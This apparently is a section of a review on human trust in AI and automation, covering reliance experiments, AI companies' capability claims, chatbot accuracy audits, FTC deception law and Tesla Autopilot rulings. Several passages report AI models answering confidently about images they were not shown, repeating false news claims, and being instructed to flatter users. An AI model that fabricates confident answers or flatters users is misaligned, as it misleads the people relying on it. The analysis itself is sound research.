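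Trust ratings can also refer to different kinds of trust. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) uses three kinds that Hoff and Bashir distinguished in 2015. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation of any kind, which can vary with age and culture. Situational trust depends on the task, the risks and the person's mood. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system. A traveller may generally trust gadgets, be wary of using one to navigate at night, and have learned that this one is excellent in cities.

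People's general tendency to trust automation seems to predict their behaviour poorly. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI. Ratings of trust in a particular system at a particular moment have predicted behaviour better, though what a rating can prove depends heavily on when it is taken.

### When people rate the machine afterwards

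Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran three experiments with a deliberately biased assistant. In the first, 169 psychology students looked at 60 images of imaginary tissue samples, made up of dark and light cells, and decided whether each patient had a fictitious disease. They had learned a simple rule, for example that more dark cells than light ones meant disease. Half of the students also saw a label that supposedly came from an AI. The label was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same ratio of dark to light cells.

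Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten misleading samples, compared with 0.69 for those without it. They made almost no errors on the other samples, so the task was easy and the wrong labels misled them.

After the task, participants rated how accurate and helpful the AI had been and how much confidence they had in health AI generally. The table shows how strongly each rating correlated with the number of errors they made on the misleading samples. The percentage in brackets is the squared correlation, or the share of the variation in errors that the rating accounts for.

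| Rating given after the task | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy | 0.563 (32%) | 0.612 (37%) | 0.055 (under 1%) |
| The AI's helpfulness | 0.544 (30%) | 0.638 (41%) | 0.051 (under 1%) |
| Confidence in health AI | 0.470 (22%) | 0.492 (24%) | 0.083 (under 1%) |

The first two columns are among the strongest evidence that people who view a machine favourably tend to adopt more of its errors. But the students gave their ratings last, so adopting the errors may have caused the favourable views. A student who examined every sample carefully would have found the AI's ten mistakes and judged it right 83% of the time, while one who copied every label would have seen no disagreement and might have judged it perfect. Even if both had started with the same trust in the AI, the student who made more errors would have ended up with the higher opinion of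 it.

The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added a phase in which everyone worked without the AI. People who had used the AI got 35% of the misleading samples wrong with its help and 18% wrong afterwards, while those who had never used it got about 5% wrong throughout. People who had used the AI also showed its bias on five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. On average, they classified 2.91 of the five in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.15 for the others.

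In the third experiment, 197 people worked both with the AI and alone, in either order. Those who started with the AI got 37% of the misleading samples wrong with it and then 33% wrong without it. Those who started alone got 7% wrong and then 37% wrong with the AI, so practising alone first had not protected them.

This time the ratings had no detectable relationship with errors, and the change from the second experiment is far too large to be due to chance. Vicente and Matute suggest that prior trust influenced people less in this experiment, but they did not measure trust beforehand in any of the three. Alternatively, people may have learned more about the AI by the time they rated it. About 81% said they had noticed its mistakes, compared with 58% of those who used it in the second experiment. People who followed the AI and later realised it was unreliable would have given it low ratings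 even though they had made many errors.

### When people rate it before the next decision

Srinivasan and Thomason avoided part of this problem by collecting a trust rating after every decision and comparing it with what the person did next. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

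Two groups of 30 people with university degrees answered science questions, one with an AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy and one with an overconfident AI. A third group, of 20 doctors, diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. The researchers looked only at cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

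These ratings can't be a result of the decisions they predict. The difference is also large, since doctors accepted errors more than three times as often when their trust was high. But the percentages are rough, because 20 doctors making 29 decisions each, with an AI that was wrong about 29% of the time, would have received only about 170 wrong diagnoses after their first trust rating.

The paper's correlations overstate how well trust predicts individual decisions. Trust correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with the rate at which people switched to the AI's answer, and at 0.50 to 0.78 with the rate at which they accepted its wrong answers. Srinivasan and Thomason calculated these correlations after averaging the decisions at each trust level, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose doctors saw half of the wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and half when it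 was low. If they accepted 26% of them at high trust and 8% at low trust, the correlation between trust and accepting a particular wrong diagnosis would be only 0.24, which explains 6% of the variation. The correlation between trust and the average acceptance rate would be 1, because there would be only two averages and a straight line can pass through any two points.

The averages also combine differences within and between doctors. Each doctor may have accepted more errors when they trusted the AI more, or doctors who trusted it more throughout may have accepted more errors than other doctors did. In the second case, a third factor such as weaker medical knowledge could explain both the trust and the errors. The AI would have been more useful to a less knowledgeable doctor, who would have had good reason to trust it and defer to it more.

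The experiment also did not raise trust in a randomly chosen group and compare that group with the other participants, which would be the best way to test whether trust causes over-reliance. The researchers instead went on to test ways of countering trust that was already too high or too low.

### Trust and checking

Trust may affect whether people look up an answer more than whether they believe it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot's first answer was right for three questions and wrong for three. Participants could also search the web or consult other AI systems, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

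Most people either visited ordinary websites for all six questions (82 people) or for none of them (63 people). Neither the particular question nor whether the chatbot was right made a detectable difference to whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit websites or other AI systems, and more likely to ask the same chatbot a further question, which is not an independent check.

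Trust also predicted agreement with wrong answers. One standard deviation more trust roughly doubled the odds of agreeing, which would raise a 50% chance to about 67%. The paper calls this prior trust, but participants filled in the four-statement questionnaire after the task. The questions were about chatbots in general, so the six answers people had just seen probably affected their ratings less, but could still have affected them.

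The same trust helped people when the chatbot was right. For someone who would otherwise have an even chance of answering correctly, the estimates imply a gain of about 13 percentage points on questions where the chatbot was right and a loss of about 9 on questions where it was wrong. The gain and loss nearly cancel out when there are equal numbers of both kinds of question, and Yazan and colleagues found no detectable effect of trust on overall accuracy. If the same estimates held for a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, extra trust would improve a person's accuracy by about 12 points, so the people who adopted the most errors would also get the most answers right.

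The number of ordinary websites people visited had no detectable relationship with their accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong, so the results don't show that trusting people made more errors because they checked less. The researchers had chosen questions for which search results were confusing or contradictory, so looking things up may help more with ordinary questions.

How difficult people thought a question was for the chatbot was a much better predictor of whether they accepted its answer than their general trust was. People who thought a question was difficult for it were far less likely to accept a wrong answer, but also far less likely to accept a right one, so their doubts about particular answers were not a good guide to when the chatbot was wrong.

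Older research gives some support to the idea that trust reduces checking. Patton averaged three correlations between people's trust in automation and how much they monitored it, and got −0.31, meaning that people who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less. But these correlations came from two studies with only 41 participants in total. When Patton included a fourth correlation, from an experiment in which people had to request extra information instead of glancing at a display, the average weakened to −0.14.

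### Why the average correlation is so low

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both how much people trusted automation and how much they used or followed it. They concluded that the average correlation across people was "quite low". Patton's dissertation, which seems to contain an earlier version of the review, reports a correlation of 0.15, meaning that trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 55% of people with above-average trust would also use automation more than average, compared with 50% if trust and use were unrelated.

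The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from an experiment with six people. Giving larger studies more weight barely changes the average. The correlations average about 0.13 for acting on an alarm, which can lead to commission errors, and about 0.21 for taking a system's silence to mean that all was well, which can lead to omission errors. The difference between these averages may well be due to chance.

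Part of the weakness comes from imperfect measurement. A questionnaire contains some random error, and so does a count of a few decisions. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust measure × reliability of behaviour measure)

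If the reliabilities were 0.9 for the questionnaire and 0.5 for the behaviour, an observed correlation of 0.15 would imply a true correlation of about 0.22. Trust would then account for 5% of the variation in behaviour instead of 2%, which is still not much.

A more important limitation is that these studies mostly counted how often people followed automation, regardless of whether it was right. Competent people will usually agree with a reliable system even if they distrust it, which hides any effect of trust. The review is good evidence that trust poorly predicts how much people use automation, but weaker evidence about how many of its errors they adopt.

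People also weigh their trust in a machine against their trust in themselves. In Patton's own experiments, participants managed a simulated warehouse or looked for hostile ships, and they used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. For example, someone who rates the automation 7 out of 10 and themselves 9 has less reason to use it than someone who rates the automation 5 and themselves 2. Researchers who asked only about trust in the automation would wrongly expect the first person to use it more.

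This helps explain how trust can predict changes in one person's behaviour without predicting differences between people. Two hypothetical users of the same system can illustrate this.

| User | Trust in week 1 | Advice accepted in week 1 | Trust in week 2 | Advice accepted in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 4 | 60% | 6 | 80% |
| Specialist | 7 | 20% | 9 | 40% |

Each user accepts more advice in the week when they trust the system more. But the specialist trusts it more than the beginner does in both weeks and accepts much less advice, so comparing the two people would suggest that trust reduces reliance, the opposite of what following either of them over time would suggest. People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 6 may express as much trust as another's 8. This makes comparisons between people less reliable but matters less when one person gives both ratings.

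Experiments that change a system's reliability show a closer connection. Patton and Wickens found that greater reliability increased both trust and the use of automation, although trust ratings rose twice as fast. Some of the studies Patton reviewed suggest that reliability affects behaviour partly through trust. But people who see a system succeed have a reason to use it more, however they feel about it, so these experiments don't show what would happen if trust rose while reliability stayed the same, as it would if an exaggerated advertisement worked.

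The low correlation across individuals doesn't rule out a useful audit, because an audit would compare the average ratings of groups. With a few hundred users in each group, random differences between people largely cancel out. But if the true correlation is as low as 0.15, raising average trust by even half a standard deviation would raise average reliance by only 0.075 standard deviations, assuming that trust causes reliance.

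### Two results that cannot both be right

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that appears to support both sides. The 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI fact-checker's verdict, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw the AI's reasons for its verdict, another saw its reasons for being more or less certain, and a third saw no reasons. Everyone could open the two documents each verdict relied on.

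Across all participants, those with more trust tended to use the AI's verdicts more often (r = 0.425), and trust accounted for 18% of the variation in use. But the paper reports negative correlations within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), so participants with more trust apparently tended to use the verdicts less often within each group.

Such reversals can happen (Simpson's paradox), but only when the groups have very different averages. If one group had low trust and low use, and another had high trust and high use, combining them could produce a positive correlation even if the correlation within each group was negative. But the groups in this experiment were very similar, with average trust between 32.0 and 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and use between 52% and 58% of the verdicts. Combining them should give a correlation of about −0.29, the average of the three correlations.

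At least one of the reported results must therefore be wrong. Reversing the signs of the group correlations wouldn't make the results consistent, since three similar groups with correlations of 0.35, 0.17 and 0.35 could not produce 0.425 together. More likely, the group figures belong to a different analysis. The paper also reports that people with more trust made less use of the documents, with a correlation of −0.29, which is exactly the average of the three group figures. If those figures describe use of the documents, they don't contradict the positive correlation of 0.425.

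Even so, that correlation is weak evidence about over-reliance. It combines the system's right and wrong verdicts, and participants used 73% of the right ones and 36% of the wrong ones. Participants also rated their trust after the task, and four of the ten statements they rated concerned their willingness to depend on the system or act on its information. People who had just chosen to use its verdicts would naturally agree with those statements. Sun (2026) reprints the experiment in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* and more accurately calls the scale a measure of "subjective reliance". The thesis uses the same participants, so it isn't independent support for the correlation.

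### Does knowing about AI protect people?

People's knowledge of AI may predict their mistakes better than their trust in it does. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task in a security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A little knowledge may make people confident enough to use a system before they learn how it fails.

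Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who understood AI less were typically more open to using it. They were also more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did things that seemed to require human qualities. A higher opinion of its abilities did not explain their openness. This casts some doubt on the idea that people rely on AI because they think it is competent, and a questionnaire about competence would miss the awe. But people who are open to using AI do not necessarily accept its errors.

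Yazan and colleagues did measure responses to errors. They also asked people how well they understood seven terms related to AI and chatbots. Those who reported more understanding were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong, and no less likely to when it was right. Trust, by contrast, helped people when the chatbot was right but hurt them when it was wrong. The people who reported more understanding weren't detectably more likely to check the chatbot's answers or less likely to agree with the wrong ones. They may have done better partly because they chose better among the remaining options after rejecting the chatbot's answer.

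People who felt they knew the topic of a question were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers, perhaps because they recognised the names in them. One question was which man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot named a kind of mosquito, which would sound right to anyone who remembered that mosquitoes spread deadly diseases.

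Using chatbots more may not protect people from chatbot errors the way knowledge does. In the same experiment, frequent users reported more understanding of AI (a correlation of 0.41) but also more trust in chatbots (0.33). When the chatbot was wrong, people who reported more understanding were more likely to answer correctly, and those who reported more trust were less likely to.

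## What have companies claimed for their systems, and were the claims accurate?

Kidd and Birhane argued that companies make their systems' mistakes more influential by exaggerating what the systems know. Comparing companies' published claims with their systems' performance can show whether they do exaggerate. The most relevant claims present AI as encyclopedic, meaning a complete and reliable source on any subject. Completeness is easier to achieve than reliability, because a chatbot will write something about almost any subject. An encyclopedia covers fewer subjects, but editors can check an entry before anyone relies on it, and readers who find no entry know to look elsewhere.

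### Galactica's three days

Meta made an early claim of this kind in 2022, when Taylor, Kardas and colleagues introduced Galactica, a language model that they said could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge". The company had trained it on about 48 million papers, along with textbooks, encyclopedias and other reference works. Taylor and colleagues thought that a language model could organise knowledge by itself, whereas search engines only point people to knowledge that others have organised. They expected such models to become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

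In their introduction, Taylor and colleagues wrote that language models can "potentially" do these things, but they left that word out of the abstract, which is the part most people read. They also acknowledged that models may invent facts by blending pieces of information. Galactica's test results were impressive for 2022 but far from encyclopedic. It got 68.2% of a set of equations right, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3, but that still left about a third wrong. It scored 20.4% on a set of hard maths problems and 52.9% on a set of medical exam questions. The medical score was a record, which shows only that Galactica did better than its rivals.

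Meta also put a demo online and advertised that Galactica could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and more (VentureBeat, 2023). Galactica did produce all these kinds of text, but some of it was wrong despite sounding plausible. Meta took the demo down after three days, on 17 November 2022.

The demo carried a notice warning users that its output might be unreliable, according to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*, which also reports experts' complaints that the output was "statistical nonsense". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Galactica was a demo and not a finished product, and compared it to a driving assistant in a car, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). That description is reasonable, but much more modest than calling Galactica the next interface to scientific knowledge.

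### From experts on call to "anything you can do on a computer"

OpenAI made broader claims for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that GPT-3 felt like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 like a college student, and GPT-5 like "a PhD-level expert" in any topic (BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*). At the launch, GPT-5 was described as "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything" (Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the company billed the model as giving "the best answer, every time". On its product page, OpenAI compared using it to having "a team of experts on call for whatever you want to know".

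Altman's comparison in the briefing was about how the model feels to talk to, which is a claim about perceived intelligence and could be true of a model that was often wrong. The other claims are about the model's answers, and OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), contains results to compare with them.

| What OpenAI tested | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 94.6% |
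| Extremely difficult science questions (GPQA), "pro" version | 88.4% |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 74.9% |
| Realistic health conversations, hard set, scored on doctors' criteria | 46.2% |
| Professional tasks from more than 40 occupations | As good as experts or better in roughly half of cases |

These results support "expert-level" for some work, but not "in anything" or "every time", since the model fell short of the experts in about half of the professional tasks. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional and that "more work remains to be done" on honesty. OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on questions about images after removing the images. It still gave a confident answer about the missing image 9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for an earlier model, o3. Experts don't usually answer confidently about an image they haven't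 seen.

Companies are much more cautious in their legal documents. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), from a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, quotes a version of OpenAI's privacy policy in which OpenAI tells people not to "rely on the factual accuracy of output from our models". Microsoft went further, stating in its terms of use that its assistant Copilot "is for entertainment purposes only". According to TechBriefly (2026), a spokesperson called the sentence "legacy language" and promised to change it after it attracted attention in 2026. The same article notes that OpenAI and xAI warn users against treating their systems' output as the truth.

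The design of other products also implies encyclopedic knowledge. Perplexity calls its product an "answer engine" and has promised accurate and trusted answers to any question. A search engine lists pages for the reader to choose from, whereas an answer engine selects the sources and writes a single reply, usually with links. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written largely by its language model, Grok. The articles were labelled as fact-checked by the same model. Musk said the goal was the whole truth, but conceded that it would never be perfect.

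When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it shifted the emphasis from what a model knows to what it can do. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* that "anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you". It also welcomed people to "the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

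The evidence in the launch text is a list of benchmarks on which Astra had the best score of any model. As with Galactica, coming first doesn't show how often the model fails, and the claim about "anything" would be false if there were even one computer task that a user can do and Astra can't. OpenAI's privacy policy still contained the sentence about not relying on factual accuracy when ConductAtlas last checked it in July 2026, eight weeks before the launch.

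### How often are the answers right?

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an October 2025 report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest study of chatbots' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading citation, which affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details, affected 20%.

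The 20% is closer to an error rate than the 45%, which is often treated as one but includes answers that were correct and badly sourced. The judges worked for broadcasters that compete with chatbots for an audience, which may have made them strict. Even so, an encyclopedia with major mistakes in a fifth of its entries would be unreliable.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, got a higher figure with a harder test. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their responses on news topics, up from 18% a year earlier. Inflection's chatbot did so in 57% and Perplexity in 47%. These figures also aren't everyday error rates, because NewsGuard started from false claims that were already circulating and asked about each one in three ways: neutrally, as if it were true, and in a way meant to get round the chatbot's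 safeguards.

The doubling also came partly from chatbots answering more often. In 2024 they often declined to discuss the news, but by 2025 they answered every prompt. A chatbot that declines 30 of 100 prompts and repeats a falsehood in 18 of the other 70 has an error rate of 18% over all the prompts but 26% over those it answered. If it then answers every prompt with the same reliability, the first figure rises to 26%, although the chatbot has become no worse at telling truth from falsehood. It is still riskier for users, because they now get false answers to some prompts it would previously have declined.

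Companies' own accuracy figures tend to be comparisons. OpenAI found that, with web search on and questions typical of real use, GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and with extra thinking time, about 80% less likely than o3's. These figures don't show how often GPT-5 is wrong. A 45% reduction would leave errors in 11% of GPT-5's responses if GPT-4o's rate was 20%, but in 22% if GPT-4o's rate was 40%.

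All these tests date from 2025, and models have improved since, for example on Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions. Results on one type of question are also weak evidence of accuracy on another. The journalists asked about recent events, which are harder for a model than the boiling point of water because its training data is soon out of date.

### Did people end up better informed?

A chatbot that makes mistakes may still leave people knowing more than they did before. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this in Britain in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They first surveyed 2,499 people just after the July 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or up to 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs before voting. Of these, 87% thought the chatbots more accurate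 than inaccurate. People used chatbots this way even though trust in AI was generally low. The researchers cite surveys in which most people said they didn't trust AI with medical or legal advice, and one in which people trusted it about as much as politicians.

In the main experiment, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics with either a search engine or a chatbot, and rated the statements again. The chatbots were based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, all now old. Research made people believe true statements more and false ones less. It widened the gap between agreement with true and false statements by 0.26 in the units of the researchers' statistical model, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine added only 0.02. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes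 on average, compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to flatter the user's existing views or to argue for one side. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people believed.

This is good evidence against the idea that chatbots generally leave people misinformed, though it doesn't quite show that chatbots are as good as search. The plausible range for the 0.02 ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about half again as effective. Luettgau and colleagues write that this range encloses the range they had decided in advance to treat as negligible, but the usual test of equivalence requires the plausible range to fit inside the negligible one. Taken literally, their result means they failed to find a difference. The experiment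 also covered only four heavily discussed issues in one country, and the models probably had plenty of good material on them.

The average also doesn't show what happened when an answer was wrong, so the result is compatible with other experiments in which people often accepted wrong answers.

Other evidence also suggests that the companies' enthusiasm isn't simply hype. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff and the American public for *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do and disagreed mostly about the future. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and concluded that most forecasters had expected too little progress. If people generally underestimate AI, a bold advertisement could make their beliefs more accurate. But both findings are about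 what the best systems can do, and a person deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know how often such answers are right.

### How a true claim can mislead

A claim that a system can do something is true if the system has done it once, but a user needs it to succeed nearly every time, or at least this time. The claim that Galactica could write encyclopedia articles, for example, was still true on the day Meta withdrew the system.

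Averages can mislead too, because users don't ask the same mix of questions as the testers. Suppose a model gets 97% of ordinary questions right and 40% of obscure ones. It will score 91% on a test with 90 ordinary questions and 10 obscure ones, and the company can truthfully advertise that figure. But a user who asks equal numbers of both will get right answers 68.5% of the time. That falls to about 40% for someone who asks almost nothing but obscure questions, as people may do if they turn to the chatbot only after failing to find an answer elsewhere.

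If a single error is enough to spoil an answer, accuracy also falls as answers get longer. If each statement has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, an answer containing 20 statements has a 67% chance of being entirely right (0.98^20). A lawyer who asks for a complete brief could therefore find the same model much less reliable than one who asks for a single citation.

Comparing a model to an expert can also give people a false idea of its mistakes, even if the comparison fairly describes its best work. People know roughly how experts fail, and that a historian with a PhD, for example, will usually say that a question about kidney disease is outside their field. Someone who hears that a model is like an expert in everything may expect it to identify questions beyond its knowledge in the same way, but language models are less dependable at this than at answering questions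 within their knowledge.

### When is a claim deceptive?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. An ad with a false headline can be deceptive even if its small print is accurate, because a reasonable person may read only the headline. This matters for AI companies that advertise their systems as experts but disclaim accuracy in their terms.

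Companies have more freedom with vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because reasonable people don't take it literally. "The best answer, every time" might count as puffery, but a company needs evidence before it publishes a specific figure.

Two FTC cases concerned claims about how well AI products performed. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. In 2025 the agency took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool's model was trained only on academic writing and was right just 53% of the time on general text, where tossing a coin would score 50% if half the texts were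 AI-written. A customer would have had little reason to expect the tool to work well on a student's essay but poorly on a product review.

These cases don't show how the FTC would judge Altman's "PhD-level expert" claim. A company can test whether a robot lawyer performs as well as a human lawyer, but Altman told reporters what talking to GPT-5 felt like, which is closer to an opinion.

### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

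The most detailed rulings on an automated system's name concern Tesla's cars. Tesla sold features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" that could steer, accelerate and brake but required a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. From May 2021, its website also described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of false advertising. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), Tesla's lawyers defended the company by pointing to numerous notices telling drivers to supervise the car. They also argued that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, not that they already could.

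Both defences failed in December 2025, when the DMV adopted an administrative judge's conclusion that the two names were misleading and broke state law (California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025)). The department noted that the cars could not operate autonomously when Tesla published the claims and still could not. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect.

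The California DMV announced in February 2026 that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so would keep its licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already renamed its other driver-assistance system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Dutch regulators approved a more restricted version of that system in April and stated that a car with it "is not self-driving". In October, while seeking approval in Europe, Tesla began using the plainer name "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept the old name on its American site (Claims Journal, *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators*, 2026).

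In December 2025 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected a claim by investors that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, had overstated the technology's safety. The judges noted that Tesla had told people the system needed a "fully attentive driver", and took Musk to mean that a driver with the technology was safer than one without it (Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025)), so in this case the warning did change the meaning of the claim. The decision doesn't contradict the DMV's, because the investors challenged different statements under different law.

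Buyers in California sued Tesla over its claim that every car it had sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let thousands of them sue together as classes (*Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel*, 2025). She thought that most buyers had probably seen the claim. Tesla doesn't pay for traditional advertising and reaches customers mainly through its own website, social media and events (*class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, 2025).

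The Ninth Circuit threw out that order on 16 October 2026. A three-judge panel held that the buyers could not show that every class member had seen the statement, so what each person saw before buying would have to be determined individually (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). The court didn't decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues. The buyers have since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

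The DMV could act on what Tesla had published without showing that any particular driver had read or believed it. The buyers, however, had to connect the statement to the people it had allegedly misled, and its presence on a website was not enough to establish that connection for all of them as a group.

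## Do names and advertising claims change belief and behaviour?

Researchers can randomly assign people to see different claims about a system, then compare what they believe and do. These experiments show fairly clearly that names and descriptions change what people expect of a system. Fewer measure whether people then rely on it more, and very few measure whether they make more mistakes.

### What drivers expect from a name

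*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers about systems that can steer a car and control its speed but need the driver's constant attention. Interviewers asked each driver about the names of two such systems, chosen at random from five, without saying who made them. About 800 people judged each name.

In a survey reported in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2019), 48% of respondents asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for "Super Cruise", "ProPilot Assist", "Traffic Jam Assist" and "Driving Assistant Plus". About 6% thought they could safely take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. Autopilot had the highest figure for every behaviour in the survey, while the other four names differed less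 from one another.

With groups of this size, a gap of 15 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Autopilot was already famous, and some drivers probably recognised it as Tesla's, so their answers may reflect years of news and publicity as well as the word itself. The names did not help people understand the systems. More people thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel for long periods with Autopilot, which required drivers to keep holding the wheel, than with Super Cruise, which allowed long periods of hands-free driving.

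The survey measured opinions rather than driving behaviour. Few of the drivers had used such a system, and someone who tells an interviewer that driving without hands is safe might still hold the wheel when driving. A poll by the motoring organisation AAA is even less direct evidence. It found that 40% of 1,003 US drivers expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves (AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*). That figure covers all the names together, so it can't show how much any one of them contributed to the misunderstanding.

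### One car under two names

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) measured participants' driving as well as their opinions. They recruited 90 people who had never driven a partially automated car and taught them to use a Cadillac with Super Cruise, after covering the maker's logos. Half were told the system was called "DriveAssist" and given materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half were told it was called "AutonoDrive" and given materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it would save them.

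Both groups received the same safety information, none of it false, but with different emphasis. For example, the AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with both hands behind her head, and the narrator of the AutonoDrive video read the section on limitations quickly and in a flat voice.

After the training, 88 of the 90 people knew that they had to watch the road at all times. But the AutonoDrive group had more confidence in the car on all eight questions about avoiding a collision, and on seven of 18 about controlling its speed and position. Chance alone would produce about one such difference in 18. The AutonoDrive group also trusted the system more to avoid conflicts with other vehicles, and were more willing to eat or hold a phone while using it. They were more likely to believe, wrongly, that the car would slow down when the speed limit fell.

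Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a motorway with a researcher in the passenger seat. The table shows how the groups drove and what they believed afterwards.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, whole drive (sampled) | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, whole drive (sampled) | 54% | 70% |
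| Took more than five seconds to retake control when the system stopped steering | 6% | 23% |
| Knew that the system does not respond to cars alongside | 84% | 44% |

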